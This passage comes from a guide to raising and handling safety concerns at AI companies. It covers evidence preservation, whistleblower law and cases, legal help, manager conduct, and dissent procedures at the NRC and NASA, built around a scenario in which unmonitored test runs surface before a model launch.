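Secretly recording the conversation with Joanna may be illegal, depending on the state. In California, recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500 or up to a year in jail. The person recorded can also sue for $5,000 or more, and a court will generally refuse to admit the recording as evidence. Federal law and New York law require only one person's consent, and that person can be the one recording, but California's rule may still apply to a call with someone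 there. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to calls that a firm's staff in Georgia had recorded with clients in California. Company policy may forbid secret recording even where it is legal. If the company's own software transcribes a meeting with everyone's knowledge, the employee can just note that a transcript exists.

Work discussions should stay on the company's approved tools. If two testers move their conversation about a missing test to a private app, even if only to speak freely, they give the company a reason to discipline them and put the evidence where an investigator may never find it. Disappearing messages are worse. After the defendants in *FTC v. Noland* (2021) learned that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating their business, they moved to the encrypted app Signal and turned on automatic deletion. They deleted the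 app just before an expert was due to copy their phones. A federal court in Arizona allowed an inference that the lost messages would have hurt their case.

An employee who expects a lawsuit, including one they may bring, has to keep relevant messages and notes, even those on a personal phone. Companies usually tell staff about this duty in a notice called a legal hold, and OpenAI treats failure to keep records under a hold as misconduct. Deleting a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Employees should not delete chat messages because they are embarrassing.

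### Employees who took documents

Copying confidential files or forwarding them to a personal email account is the riskiest way to preserve evidence. Company security systems may detect it within minutes, and it gives the employer a reason for dismissal unrelated to the concern. Under the contributing-factor test, the employer may be able to use that reason to show that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

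American courts have no single rule on whether whistleblowers may take company documents. For staff in California, the most important decision is probably *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), from the federal appeals court that covers the western states. Mary Cafasso suspected that her employer was cheating the government and copied almost eleven gigabytes of its data shortly before she lost her job. The court upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether whistleblowers may sometimes take documents, but said they would have to show why taking those particular documents was reasonably necessary, and Cafasso had taken far too much to show that.

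In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), another appeals court listed what judges should weigh: how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained, why the employee handed them over, what the company's privacy policy required, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy. Kathy Niswander got the files in her ordinary work and gave them only to her own lawyers, which counted in her favour. But the files were confidential customer records not directly relevant to her pay discrimination claim, and she lost.

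Some employees who copied documents have won in court, at least in part. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, copied files and reported his suspicions to regulators, and the bank sued him. In 2017 a federal judge refused to reject his whistleblower defences before trial, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million, more than six years after the bank sued. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), New Jersey's highest court drew a fine distinction that few people would want to rely on. It held that a personnel manager who had copied more than 1,800 pages could be dismissed for taking them, but that her employer could not punish her for her lawyer's use of one of them in her discrimination case.

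Copying documents can also reduce what an employee wins in a lawsuit. Christine McKennon copied her employer's confidential papers as "insurance" in case it dismissed her because of her age. The employer learned of this only after it had dismissed her and she had sued. In 1995 the US Supreme Court held that she could still pursue her claim. But it also held that someone in her position generally couldn't get the job back or be paid for future earnings, and that back pay would normally stop on the day the employer found out.

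### Reports to the government and to lawyers

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Wilson and colleagues point out that it does not cover disclosures to the press or the public. They also argue that whistleblowers may not need to reveal trade secrets at all, because a finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret even when the testing method is.

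The immunity has a large gap for AI safety concerns. It may not apply when an employee tells an official about a dangerous but lawful launch, because the employee is not reporting a suspected violation of law. It covers trade secret claims but doesn't clearly cover breach of contract claims, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager had carried boxes of company documents out of the building and given them to his lawyer. He asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's trade secret claim under the immunity. The court refused because it couldn't yet tell what he had taken or whether he planned to use it for anything else, and ordered him to hand over the documents.

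The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in this way in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had silenced. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. So the rule also applies to AI companies that have no publicly traded shares. It covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, so a safety concern has to involve securities law for the rule to apply.

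### When the best evidence has to stay at work

The evaluator's best evidence is the results table, the draft report and the emails with Joanna and Sam. All of it is on the company's systems, and the evaluator can't safely take copies home. The company could close the evaluator's account in the middle of a meeting, leaving them without the evidence when they need it.

One partial solution is for the evaluator to keep a second, much barer log at home while still employed. The entry for 7 April might read: "Told my manager in person at 11:00 about a gap in our testing. She said the team would fix it after launch. Confirmed by email at 12:10." This contains no figures and doesn't describe the model, so it is far easier to defend than a copied spreadsheet. It is still about work, though, so someone with a very strict agreement should ask a lawyer first.

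The evaluator can also note details that would help someone find each document, such as the folder name, the report version or the date of the email. File names can be confidential too, so a neutral description such as "the test results table for the first week of April" may be safer. If there is a lawsuit, the evaluator's lawyer can ask the company to preserve that table and then demand a copy. A regulator can use the same information. A request for a specific document is much harder to evade than one for "anything about monitoring".

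Evidence is also more likely to survive when more people have it. If the employee emails Joanna a link to the results table, her account will hold a copy of the email, and a report to Compliance with the same link will create a case file. The company controls these copies too, but it would have to delete them from several places, and doing so after a legal hold could be a crime.

California employees have a right to a copy of any employment document they signed. They can also get copies of personnel records about their performance within 30 days of a written request. A tester who worries about a bad rating can therefore request records of earlier good ratings instead of forwarding them to a personal email account.

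These measures may fail when the safety concern is about something legal. Unless someone sues or an agency investigates, nobody outside the company can force it to produce the results table, and the evaluator will have only an account of what the table contained.

### When to see an independent lawyer

An ordinary disagreement about a test result doesn't call for a lawyer, but an employee should get advice before:

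- signing an exit agreement, or anything else that limits what they can say;
- reporting something that could be a crime, or that they took part in themselves;
- giving documents to anyone outside the company;
- going to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist;
- answering questions in an investigation into their own conduct.

A demotion or dismissal soon after raising a concern is another reason to call a lawyer quickly, because some claims, such as those under Sarbanes-Oxley, have short deadlines.

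The company's lawyers can't fill this role, because their client is the company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential, can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers. But the privilege belongs to the company, which can give those conversations to a prosecutor or use them against the employee. California's professional rules require company lawyers to explain whom they represent when they know or should know that the company's interests conflict with those of the person they are talking to. An employee who hears this explanation at the start of an interview should consider asking for time to find their own lawyer.

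The employee should write to that lawyer from a personal account on a personal device. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged, because she sent them from her work account after the company had told staff that it might read their messages. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open.

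AIWI puts typical legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, but it lists three organisations that offer free, privileged advice before any disclosure and will take a first call anonymously: LASST, Psst and The Signals Network. All three also give grants. LASST focuses on AI safety and pays only for legal costs in American cases, while the other two can also help with expenses such as living costs and mental health care. Psst also runs an encrypted "safe" where workers can leave a concern and be matched with others who have reported something similar. This could suit an employee who suspects that colleagues share the worry but is afraid to ask them. The employee should first ask Psst's lawyers what they may put in the safe.

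### Third Opinion

A lawyer can explain whether the law protects a concern, but usually can't judge whether the concern is technically sound. The people best able to judge that may all work at the employee's own company, and asking an outside expert could reveal confidential information. Third Opinion is a free service that tries to solve this problem. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it in December 2024 and described it in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024).

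The employee submits a question to AIWI anonymously through the Tor network, which hides where a message came from. The question must not contain confidential information or anything that identifies the employee or the company. AIWI's staff help refine it, often in an anonymous call, and look for independent experts, whom the employee can suggest or veto. The staff pass answers and follow-up questions between the employee and the experts, and delete the conversation after 21 days without activity.

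AIWI's *Third Opinion* page recommends asking about thresholds and common practice. The evaluator in the example could ask, "What share of a new model's long test runs should a developer monitor before release, and when would a gap be most worrying?" The evaluator couldn't ask whether it was bad that the company monitored only 68% of its long test runs, because a competitor would like to know that and colleagues might recognise the figure. If two experts answered that a monitor matters most on the longest runs, the evaluator would have a stronger argument to take back to Joanna.

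A vague question will get a vague answer, and an expert who doesn't know what the model can do may have to reply that it depends. Finding experts and getting their answers can take several weeks, so the service wouldn't have helped the evaluator before the review on 15 April unless AIWI could speed it up. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It also warns people who ask for help finding a support organisation that the conversation isn't legally privileged and could come out in court. The same is presumably true of Third Opinion, so anyone who already expects a lawsuit should talk to a lawyer first, and ask whether they need to save the conversation before AIWI deletes it.

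## What should a manager do when someone brings a concern?

On 7 April, the evaluator told Joanna Pike that 420 test runs had no monitor score. Joanna had eight days before the launch review to find out whether the reviewers knew. She said she would ask, and she did, but the evaluator had wanted an answer by Friday the 10th and got one on the 14th, the day before the review. Joanna was friendly and the draft report was corrected in time, but there was hardly any time left to argue about the launch itself.

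### What companies and standards ask of managers

OpenAI expects its managers to "listen thoughtfully, take concerns seriously, promptly escalate issues" and make people feel safe to speak up, especially when they are unsure or uncomfortable. This takes up one paragraph of a 13-page policy. OpenAI doesn't define "promptly". It warns that managers who retaliate can be dismissed, but mentions no consequence for managers who fail to act on a concern.

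The clause also doesn't make fully clear what a manager has to pass on. Since OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, it presumably doesn't want managers to send every concern to Compliance. The sensible reading is that managers should settle the concerns they have the knowledge and authority to settle, and escalate the rest.

*Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022), by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, recommends that companies make line managers official recipients of reports, since staff go to them anyway. Companies should regularly train managers to recognise a report, keep it confidential, record it and give feedback, and should consider how managers handle reports when reviewing their performance. They should also warn staff that a manager may be less impartial than a dedicated channel, and less able to protect their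 identity.

Training managers to recognise a report is useful because few employees say they are making one. *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), a voluntary international guideline, counts spoken reports as whistleblowing. It defines wrongdoing to include acts and omissions that endanger public health or safety, so a remark about the skipped biological weapons test could qualify as a report even if no rule required the test.

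ISO also defines harm to the reporter more broadly than OpenAI does. OpenAI defines retaliation as action against someone because they raised a concern, or action meant to discourage concerns. ISO adds failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Under that standard, a manager who does nothing while the team shuns a colleague for raising a concern is also at fault.

### From the first conversation to an answer

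Many concerns need no procedure. If Joanna had known that another team had already monitored the long runs, she could have settled the matter by showing the evaluator the scores. A manager needs the steps below when a concern could change a decision and they can't settle it on the spot.

The manager should first hear the person out, which is hard for someone who knows the subject well. Joanna replied that the monitoring team knew about a length limit and would fix it after the launch. That was useful, but the evaluator was worried about what the launch reviewers knew. Asking "What do you want to happen, and by when?" would have helped. The person may also express the concern badly. *Recommended Practices for Anti-Retaliation Programs*, from the American workplace safety regulator OSHA, tells employers to protect people who are "incorrect or unpleasant" in raising a concern, and to follow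 up on even those concerns that appear trivial.

The manager should then restate the concern in writing on the same day. Transparency International recommends that whoever takes a spoken report should offer the reporter a chance to check, correct and sign the notes. An email is enough for most safety concerns. Joanna could have answered the evaluator's email like this:

> Thanks, that's what I understood too. The draft says we monitored every run and we didn't, so I'll get that corrected whatever else happens. The chair of the launch review, not me, decides whether to launch before we've monitored the long runs. May I forward your email? I'll do it by Thursday and tell you on Friday what the chair decided and why. You can also go to Compliance at any point.

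This email separates the facts from the decision. Sam Odell, who runs monitoring, established the facts in two days. Whether to launch without scores for the 360 long runs was a matter of judgement. A manager who confuses the two may think a corrected number ("it's only 360") answers the concern, when it doesn't address the evaluator's worry about long runs.

Joanna also has to find out who makes the decision. She doesn't approve launches, so her view that the first 780 runs looked fine should reach the chair as her opinion, alongside the evaluator's. If the evaluator agrees, forwarding their own words is better than summarising them, because a manager who disagrees with a concern may unintentionally leave out its best argument.

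The date for escalating should depend on when the company will make the decision. Transparency International allows up to three months for the first feedback on a report, which may suit a fraud investigation but is too long when a launch review is eight days away. If Joanna had reached the chair by the 9th, the chair could have asked Sam for the longest runs first or moved the review.

When she reports back, Joanna should give the decision-maker's reasons. On 14 April she told the evaluator that she disagreed about waiting because nothing in the first 780 runs looked bad. The evaluator still didn't know whether the chair agreed with that reasoning or had considered that long runs might be different. If a manager can't share all the reasons, they should explain why. The answer also affects later concerns. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from SIOP, an American society of workplace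 psychologists, summarises research showing that conditions after an employee speaks up can influence whether they do it again.

Finally, the manager has to watch how other people treat the employee. If a concern delays a launch, colleagues may lose a holiday or a bonus, and they will probably know who raised the concern. Joanna should notice if the evaluator stops getting meeting invitations or loses access to data, and should ask the evaluator in private how things are going. Transparency International suggests checks after three months, six months, a year and two years. Someone else may have to do the later checks, because managers change jobs.

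### Common mistakes

A manager who learns of an anonymous report may want to know who made it. In the skipped-test case, the director could probably guess, since only two other people knew that the director had skipped the test. The director should not try to confirm the guess by asking around, comparing writing styles or checking who opened the launch checklist. Transparency International classes any attempt to identify a whistleblower as detrimental conduct, which companies should prohibit. Searching for the reporter is also legally unwise, because it can help an employee prove later that the manager knew or suspected who made the report.

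An anonymous concern can be well founded, though some managers may assume that people who won't give their names are troublemakers. Transparency International cites figures from NAVEX, the hotline company, in which organisations substantiated 39% of anonymous reports of ordinary corporate misconduct and 50% of named ones. The gap doesn't show that the anonymous reporters were less honest, because anonymous reports are harder to check.

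Managers also shouldn't investigate matters they are involved in. The director who skipped the test can still order it, and should, if the tester's argument is convincing. But the director shouldn't judge whether skipping it was acceptable or interview the tester's colleagues. It would be better to write down what happened, leave every document unchanged, and hand the question to the vice-president or Compliance. A manager who hears about the copied confidential files should do the same, even if uninvolved, because amateur questioning could warn the person who copied them.

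A manager shouldn't promise total secrecy when an employee asks, "Can this stay between us?" OpenAI expects managers to escalate, and a manager can't keep a serious danger secret, so they may soon have to break the promise. They can honestly say, "I'll tell only the people who need to know, and I'll talk to you before I use your name. If you'd rather stay anonymous, you can use the hotline before you tell me any more."

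The last mistake is letting a concern go no further than a one-to-one meeting. The manager explains the decision, the employee nods, and each thinks the other will handle any follow-up. A manager can prevent this by agreeing with the employee, before the meeting ends, who will do what's next and by when, and by recording the concern wherever the team tracks its other unfinished work, unless it's confidential.

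### Why the company may know what the manager knows

Under American agency law, a company usually counts as knowing what its employees learn in their work, if the information matters to their duties. So if Joanna had told nobody about the missing scores and the company had published the claim that it monitored every run, a court might have treated the company as knowing about a problem it had no chance to fix.

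SB 53, California's frontier AI law, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. It is unclear whether that period starts when a line manager learns of the incident or only when someone more senior does, so a manager who hears about one should pass it on the same day.

A manager's motives can also make the company liable. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, said that two supervisors resented his military duties and had disciplined him unfairly. A vice-president of human resources relied partly on that disciplinary record when she dismissed him. The US Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the vice-president didn't share the supervisors' bias. The case concerned discrimination against military personnel, but courts have applied its reasoning to retaliation cases. A company therefore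 can't protect itself just by having HR approve the manager's recommendation.

### Performance reviews after a concern

Like OpenAI, ISO excludes ordinary performance management from its definition of harm to a whistleblower, but only if it is unrelated to the whistleblowing. A manager who stops giving feedback for fear of a lawsuit doesn't help the employee and may have trouble justifying a poor rating later.

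The manager should keep holding the employee to the same standards and timetable as everyone else, and should support any criticism of their work with specific examples. The employee can dispute a claim like "Two of your five reports were more than a week late", whereas a vague criticism like "Not aligned with the team's priorities" could easily be a description of the concern itself.

OSHA suggests questions to ask before disciplining someone who has made a report. Did the report influence the decision in any way? Has the employer disciplined other people as severely for the same conduct? Has a manager who wasn't involved reviewed the decision? Could other staff see it as retaliation? These questions are just as useful before giving the person a poor performance rating.

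Suppose that on 30 March, a week before she heard about the missing scores, Joanna drafted a review rating the evaluator below expectations because of the two late reports. The reviews are due on 14 April. Raising the rating to avoid trouble would be unfair to colleagues who also missed deadlines, and it would contradict any later criticism of the same problem. Postponing the review until the matter has calmed down would single out the evaluator, and a delay past the 90-day period in which California law can presume retaliation would look calculated.

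Joanna should leave the draft as it is and preserve its version history, which can show that she chose the rating before 7 April. She should then tell HR that the evaluator has since raised a concern, and ask for a manager outside the launch to check the rating. That manager needs the dates of the reports and the ratings of other people who were late, but doesn't need to know about the concern. If that manager confirms the rating, Joanna can deliver it on 14 April, in a meeting separate from any discussion of the monitoring.

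American law gives some support to going ahead with the rating. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an employer doesn't show a retaliatory motive just by carrying on with something it was already contemplating. But that case was under federal discrimination law, and California's contributing-factor test puts a heavier burden on the company. The draft of 30 March would be the company's best evidence that it would have given the same rating anyway.

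Some changes to the facts would change this advice:

- If a colleague was just as late and got a normal rating, Joanna should raise the evaluator's.
- If one report was late because the evaluator was checking the missing scores, she shouldn't count it.
- If the draft complains that the evaluator "raises too many objections before launches", she should delete that and ask the other manager to reconsider the whole rating. The earlier objections may have legal protection of their own.
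- If she had only meant to write a poor review and had no draft or earlier notes, the company would have little to show that the concern didn't influence her. The outside manager should then set the rating from the evidence.

The concern could still affect the rating after Joanna submits it. Many companies hold meetings where managers compare ratings across teams, and somebody may say, "Isn't that the one who tried to hold up the launch?" If that happens, Joanna should object and tell HR, because the concern may now influence a rating that was unrelated to it on 30 March.

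### How managers react to a challenge

Research suggests that managers need more than good intentions, because they tend to rate people who try to change existing practices lower than people who defend them. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) calls these behaviours challenging and supportive voice, and examines them in three studies, summarised in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*. In data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who challenged more got lower performance ratings and people who were supportive got higher ones. In an experiment, 45 business students and working professionals who read about an employee speaking up rated a challenging employee as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer than a supportive one, and were less likely to accept the challenging employee's ideas. Another experiment, with 51 teams of four undergraduates,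 also linked challenging to lower ratings and less support for the person's suggestions.

The experiments matter because the people in the restaurants who challenged more might really have been worse at their jobs. But the experiments used students with no history together, who may react differently from a research team that argues every day. Burris and colleagues (2022) also report that studies disagree, with some linking speaking up to higher ratings. The disagreement may come partly from studies that don't separate objections from helpful suggestions.

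More recent work supports the finding about challenges. AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*, a research news release, describes a study of 143 professionals on MBA courses in China and 266 of their employees. The researchers also ran an experiment and, according to NC State (2025), mostly confirmed their predictions that leaders find challenges more threatening and give less power to the people who make them, and that the effect is weaker when the employee also helps the leader with their work. A good relationship may not prevent this reaction. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that leaders were no more receptive to objections from employees with whom they felt they had a strong relationship, which surprised the researchers.

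Managers who feel insecure about their ability may react worst to concerns. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, found that managers at an oil and gas company who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers also asked for less input, judged an employee more harshly for speaking up, and made less use of the employee's ideas. Defensiveness explained the effect. This could matter at a fast-growing AI company that promotes researchers to management before they have learned to manage people.

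A manager's openness seems to encourage people to speak up, but only modestly. Detert and Burris (2007) studied a restaurant chain in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, and Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* gives the details. Among 3,149 crew members, leadership behaviour explained an additional 6% of the variation in how much people spoke up, after the researchers accounted for personality and other factors. In a second study, they followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Leadership behaviour explained an additional 2% of the variation once they accounted for how much each person had spoken up before, and 8% without that adjustment. Openness was the only leadership behaviour that still predicted speaking up in the second study.

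Detert and Burris thought these figures might be near the low end, because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to "the store down the street". AI researchers can also change employers easily, but unvested shares may keep them from leaving, so openness might matter either more or less for them. The study also can't prove that openness caused people to speak up. Its most useful distinction is between a manager who says the door is open and one who visibly welcomes what people bring. Joanna would show that welcome by going to find the evaluator on Friday with an answer.

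None of these studies tested the written restatement or the fixed date. The case for them is that they don't depend on the manager's mood, since a manager who feels threatened by a concern has still promised to answer it by a set date.

### When the pressure comes from above

Joanna may agree with the evaluator but be unable to do much. In interviews for *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010), employees who thought speaking up was risky or futile blamed leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as they blamed their immediate boss. If a vice-president humiliates people in launch reviews, an open-minded manager can't make up for it.

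Pay can add to the pressure. OSHA warns employers against tying supervisors' bonuses to low numbers of reported injuries, because this rewards supervisors for discouraging reports. A bonus for meeting a launch date could have a similar effect on a manager at an AI company. If a delay would cost Joanna money, she should tell the chair when she passes on her opinion of the evaluator's concern.

A manager who passes on a concern takes some risk too. OpenAI's ban on retaliation also covers people who help someone else raise a concern, and California's general whistleblower law protects managers who report suspected violations. But federal labour law excludes supervisors from its protection for group complaints, with a narrow exception. An employer generally can't punish a supervisor for refusing to break that law, for example one who won't discipline two testers for a protected joint complaint.

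If the chair rejects the evaluator's concern, Joanna's next step depends on the reason. Suppose the chair knew about the 360 runs, considered that long runs might be different, and decided to launch because the company could withdraw the model quickly. The chair had the authority and the facts, so Joanna should normally accept the decision, even if she would have waited. She can still ask for conditions, such as finishing the missing runs by 23 April and agreeing now on what result would make the company restrict the model. She should then give the evaluator the chair's reasons, and can say that she disagreed.

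If the chair rejected the concern without knowing an important fact, Joanna should send that fact in writing and ask for a new answer before the launch. If that fails, she can go to Compliance, which at OpenAI checks that the right people are deciding with enough information. AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely senior management is to be unaware of the problem. If senior managers already know, repeating the facts probably won't change their minds, and Joanna will need new evidence or someone else with authority over the launch. AIWI found no separate route in OpenAI's policy for reporting misconduct by senior leaders, so a manager with a complaint about a senior leader may want legal advice first.

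A manager should always refuse certain instructions from above. If the chair tells Joanna to leave the false sentence about monitoring in a report the company will publish, she should refuse and report the instruction. She should do the same if a vice-president tells her to take the evaluator off the project for causing trouble. Carrying out that order could make her part of the retaliation, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers fraud at listed companies, lets an employee bring a claim against an individual manager as well as the company.

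Whatever the chair decides, Joanna should tell the evaluator which channels remain, including outside authorities. OSHA says employers must not discourage reports to the government or require staff to report internally first. Joanna may think taking the concern further would be a mistake, and she can explain why she accepts the chair's decision. But she shouldn't warn the evaluator that doing so would hurt their career, even as friendly advice, because from a manager that could sound like a threat.

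## Which team norms make disagreement routine?

In the week before the launch review, Joanna Pike and the evaluator had to work out for themselves who should hear about the 360 unmonitored runs, by when, and whether the launch would wait. By then, anyone who asked for more time seemed to be attacking the launch. A team can agree on rules for these questions months earlier, before anyone knows whose project the rules will delay.

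### Five rules to agree on before a launch

*Written launch criteria* state which results would stop a launch and who can make an exception. If the evaluator's team had written in February that the monitor must score at least 98% of long-task runs, the evaluator would only have had to point out in April that it had scored 68%. The team needs to write the criteria before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold the model has already met. Criteria can't cover a danger nobody thought of, so the team also needs a way to handle other objections.

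A *decision log* is a shared record of each important decision, any dissent and the reply to it. If the chair of the launch review had decided to go ahead, the entry might have read:

> *Decision, 15 April:* The chair decided to launch tomorrow, with 360 long-task runs still unmonitored.
>
> *Objection (evaluator):* The model may behave differently on long runs. Wait for the scores, due 23 April.
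>
> *Reply (chair):* That's possible, but only 500 customers will have access for the first two weeks, and we can withdraw the model within an hour.
>
> *What would change this:* Any of the 360 runs scoring above the alert threshold. Sam Odell will report by 23 April.

The last line is the most useful because it assigns someone to find out whether the evaluator was right. It also lets the evaluator set the argument aside for a week without giving it up.

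The team should *name a person who must answer safety objections* in writing before the launch. That person doesn't have to agree with the objections, but shouldn't be someone who gets a bonus for launching on time.

The team should *set a period for objections*, for example from the day the draft safety report circulates until two working days before the review. People then know when to speak, and the chair has time to respond. The chair should still accept a late objection if it contains new information, and shouldn't treat silence as agreement.

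Finally, anyone with an unresolved objection should have *the right to take it one level up without permission*. Putting this right in writing makes it normal to go over a manager's head. The rule has to specify whether the launch waits for an answer. If it doesn't, the launch can go ahead just because a busy vice-president hasn't opened the email. A reasonable default is that the launch waits up to two working days, and the vice-president can shorten the wait only by answering.

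### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed procedures for handling staff disagreement. An employee who objects to a draft can file a *non-concurrence*. Once the NRC has adopted a position, the employee can file a *differing professional opinion* on a technical, legal or policy matter.

Employees, including managers, and contractors can file a differing professional opinion, alone or as a group. Commissioners and certain staff in confidential or policy-making posts can't. The agency normally expects people to try an informal discussion first. It doesn't accept anonymous filings under this process, but a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay unnamed. In the directive that the NRC (2023) issued for the programme, the process had these steps:

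1. The employee describes the agency's position, the objection to it, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and possible alternatives. The employee can also suggest reviewers.
2. The programme manager screens the filing within 10 business days, and can spend another 10 trying to get the employee and the decision-maker to agree.
3. If they don't agree, the agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, including one from the employee's list, and a senior chair from another office. Members shouldn't have authority over the employee or, as far as possible, have helped to form the disputed position.
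4. The panel agrees a short summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and reports within 75 business days.
5. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and gives written reasons.

These limits added up to 135 business days, or about six months, but they were goals that the agency could extend. An employee who disagreed with the decision had 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official, or to the commissioners if the employee's office reported directly to them. Contractors couldn't appeal. The agency aimed to decide appeals within another 77 business days.

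The agreed summary in the fourth step is worth copying because it prevents a panel from spending months answering a question the employee didn't ask. The directive also required panels to ignore the employee's motives and qualifications, and managers to give employees working time to prepare their case. In return, employees had to carry out their tasks under the final decision even if they still disagreed.

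The fifth step is weaker. The independent panel's recommendations aren't binding, and the manager who decides may have a stake in the answer, because that manager normally heads the office that produced the disputed document. The appeal partly corrects this.

### Fear and delay at the NRC

Some NRC staff fear the consequences of using the agency's procedure for disagreement, even though it is a good one. The agency released an internal study of reprisal in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 2015 survey of all staff, about 62% said they would be willing to use one of the two processes and about 15% said they were unwilling. Of those unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About a third of all staff thought that using the processes harmed people's careers, and about half didn't know whether it did.

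People who had filed objections gave bleaker answers. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three quarters of those surveyed said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Few people file objections, so the survey was small, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But there is some evidence besides their own accounts. In 2010 the agency's inspector general confirmed several cases in which someone's rating fell just after they filed a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that the filing was the cause.

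The NRC's study concluded that the data didn't prove reprisal was widespread. Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, went further in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). The study's position is easier to defend, because the NRC had never asked all its staff whether they had experienced reprisal, a serious omission for an agency that had run the programme for decades. The wider climate had also improved. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with no significant change after 2009.

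A separate review, Harrison (2018), *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, gathered more than 400 concerns about the two processes. People who filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, and the managers who decided them mostly about how much time it took. Harrison recommended a simpler review for minor or repeated issues, and an ombudsman (a neutral person who helps settle disputes informally).

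Delay can make a review useless. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators had exploded. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with only one generator, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the agency's approval. Had the 2023 timetable applied, the decision on those opinions could have come about four months after the 62 days ended.

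The agency has since set much shorter targets for resolving disagreements. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to settle a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15. The agency ranks cases by their importance for safety, checks whether it has already answered the same objection, and frees the assigned staff from other work. In two trials, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

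Freeing reviewers from other work seems a clear improvement, since they used to review cases on top of their normal jobs. But the agency made the changes under legal and political pressure to speed up licensing. Two quick trials can't show that the reviews are still thorough, and neither involved a differing professional opinion. The two processes together handle about ten cases a year or fewer, so it could take several years to find out whether faster reviews miss more.

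### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's formal dissent

NASA's process gives more weight to getting a disagreement to the right person because of two space shuttle accidents, each of which killed seven astronauts.

On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA on a conference call that cold could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. They recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. A seal failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. A presidential commission later found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the original recommendation, or that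 the engineers still opposed the launch.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, but managers didn't pursue their requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strong email objecting but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. The accident board found that managers had expected engineers to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. It recommended a technical authority independent of the people responsible for schedules and budgets, and NASA later created one.

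Under NASA's current rules for space flight projects, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. The second option matters because it lets people support a decision they disagree with, without pretending to agree or starting a formal procedure.

In a formal dissent at NASA, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an urgent case, they can present the dissent orally and write the document later. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter in writing and into the project's records. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

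Under these rules, the Thiokol engineers' objection would have gone to the senior officials who didn't hear it in 1986, if someone had been willing to file it. Rocha would have had the right to send his objection upwards, though he might still have been afraid to do so.

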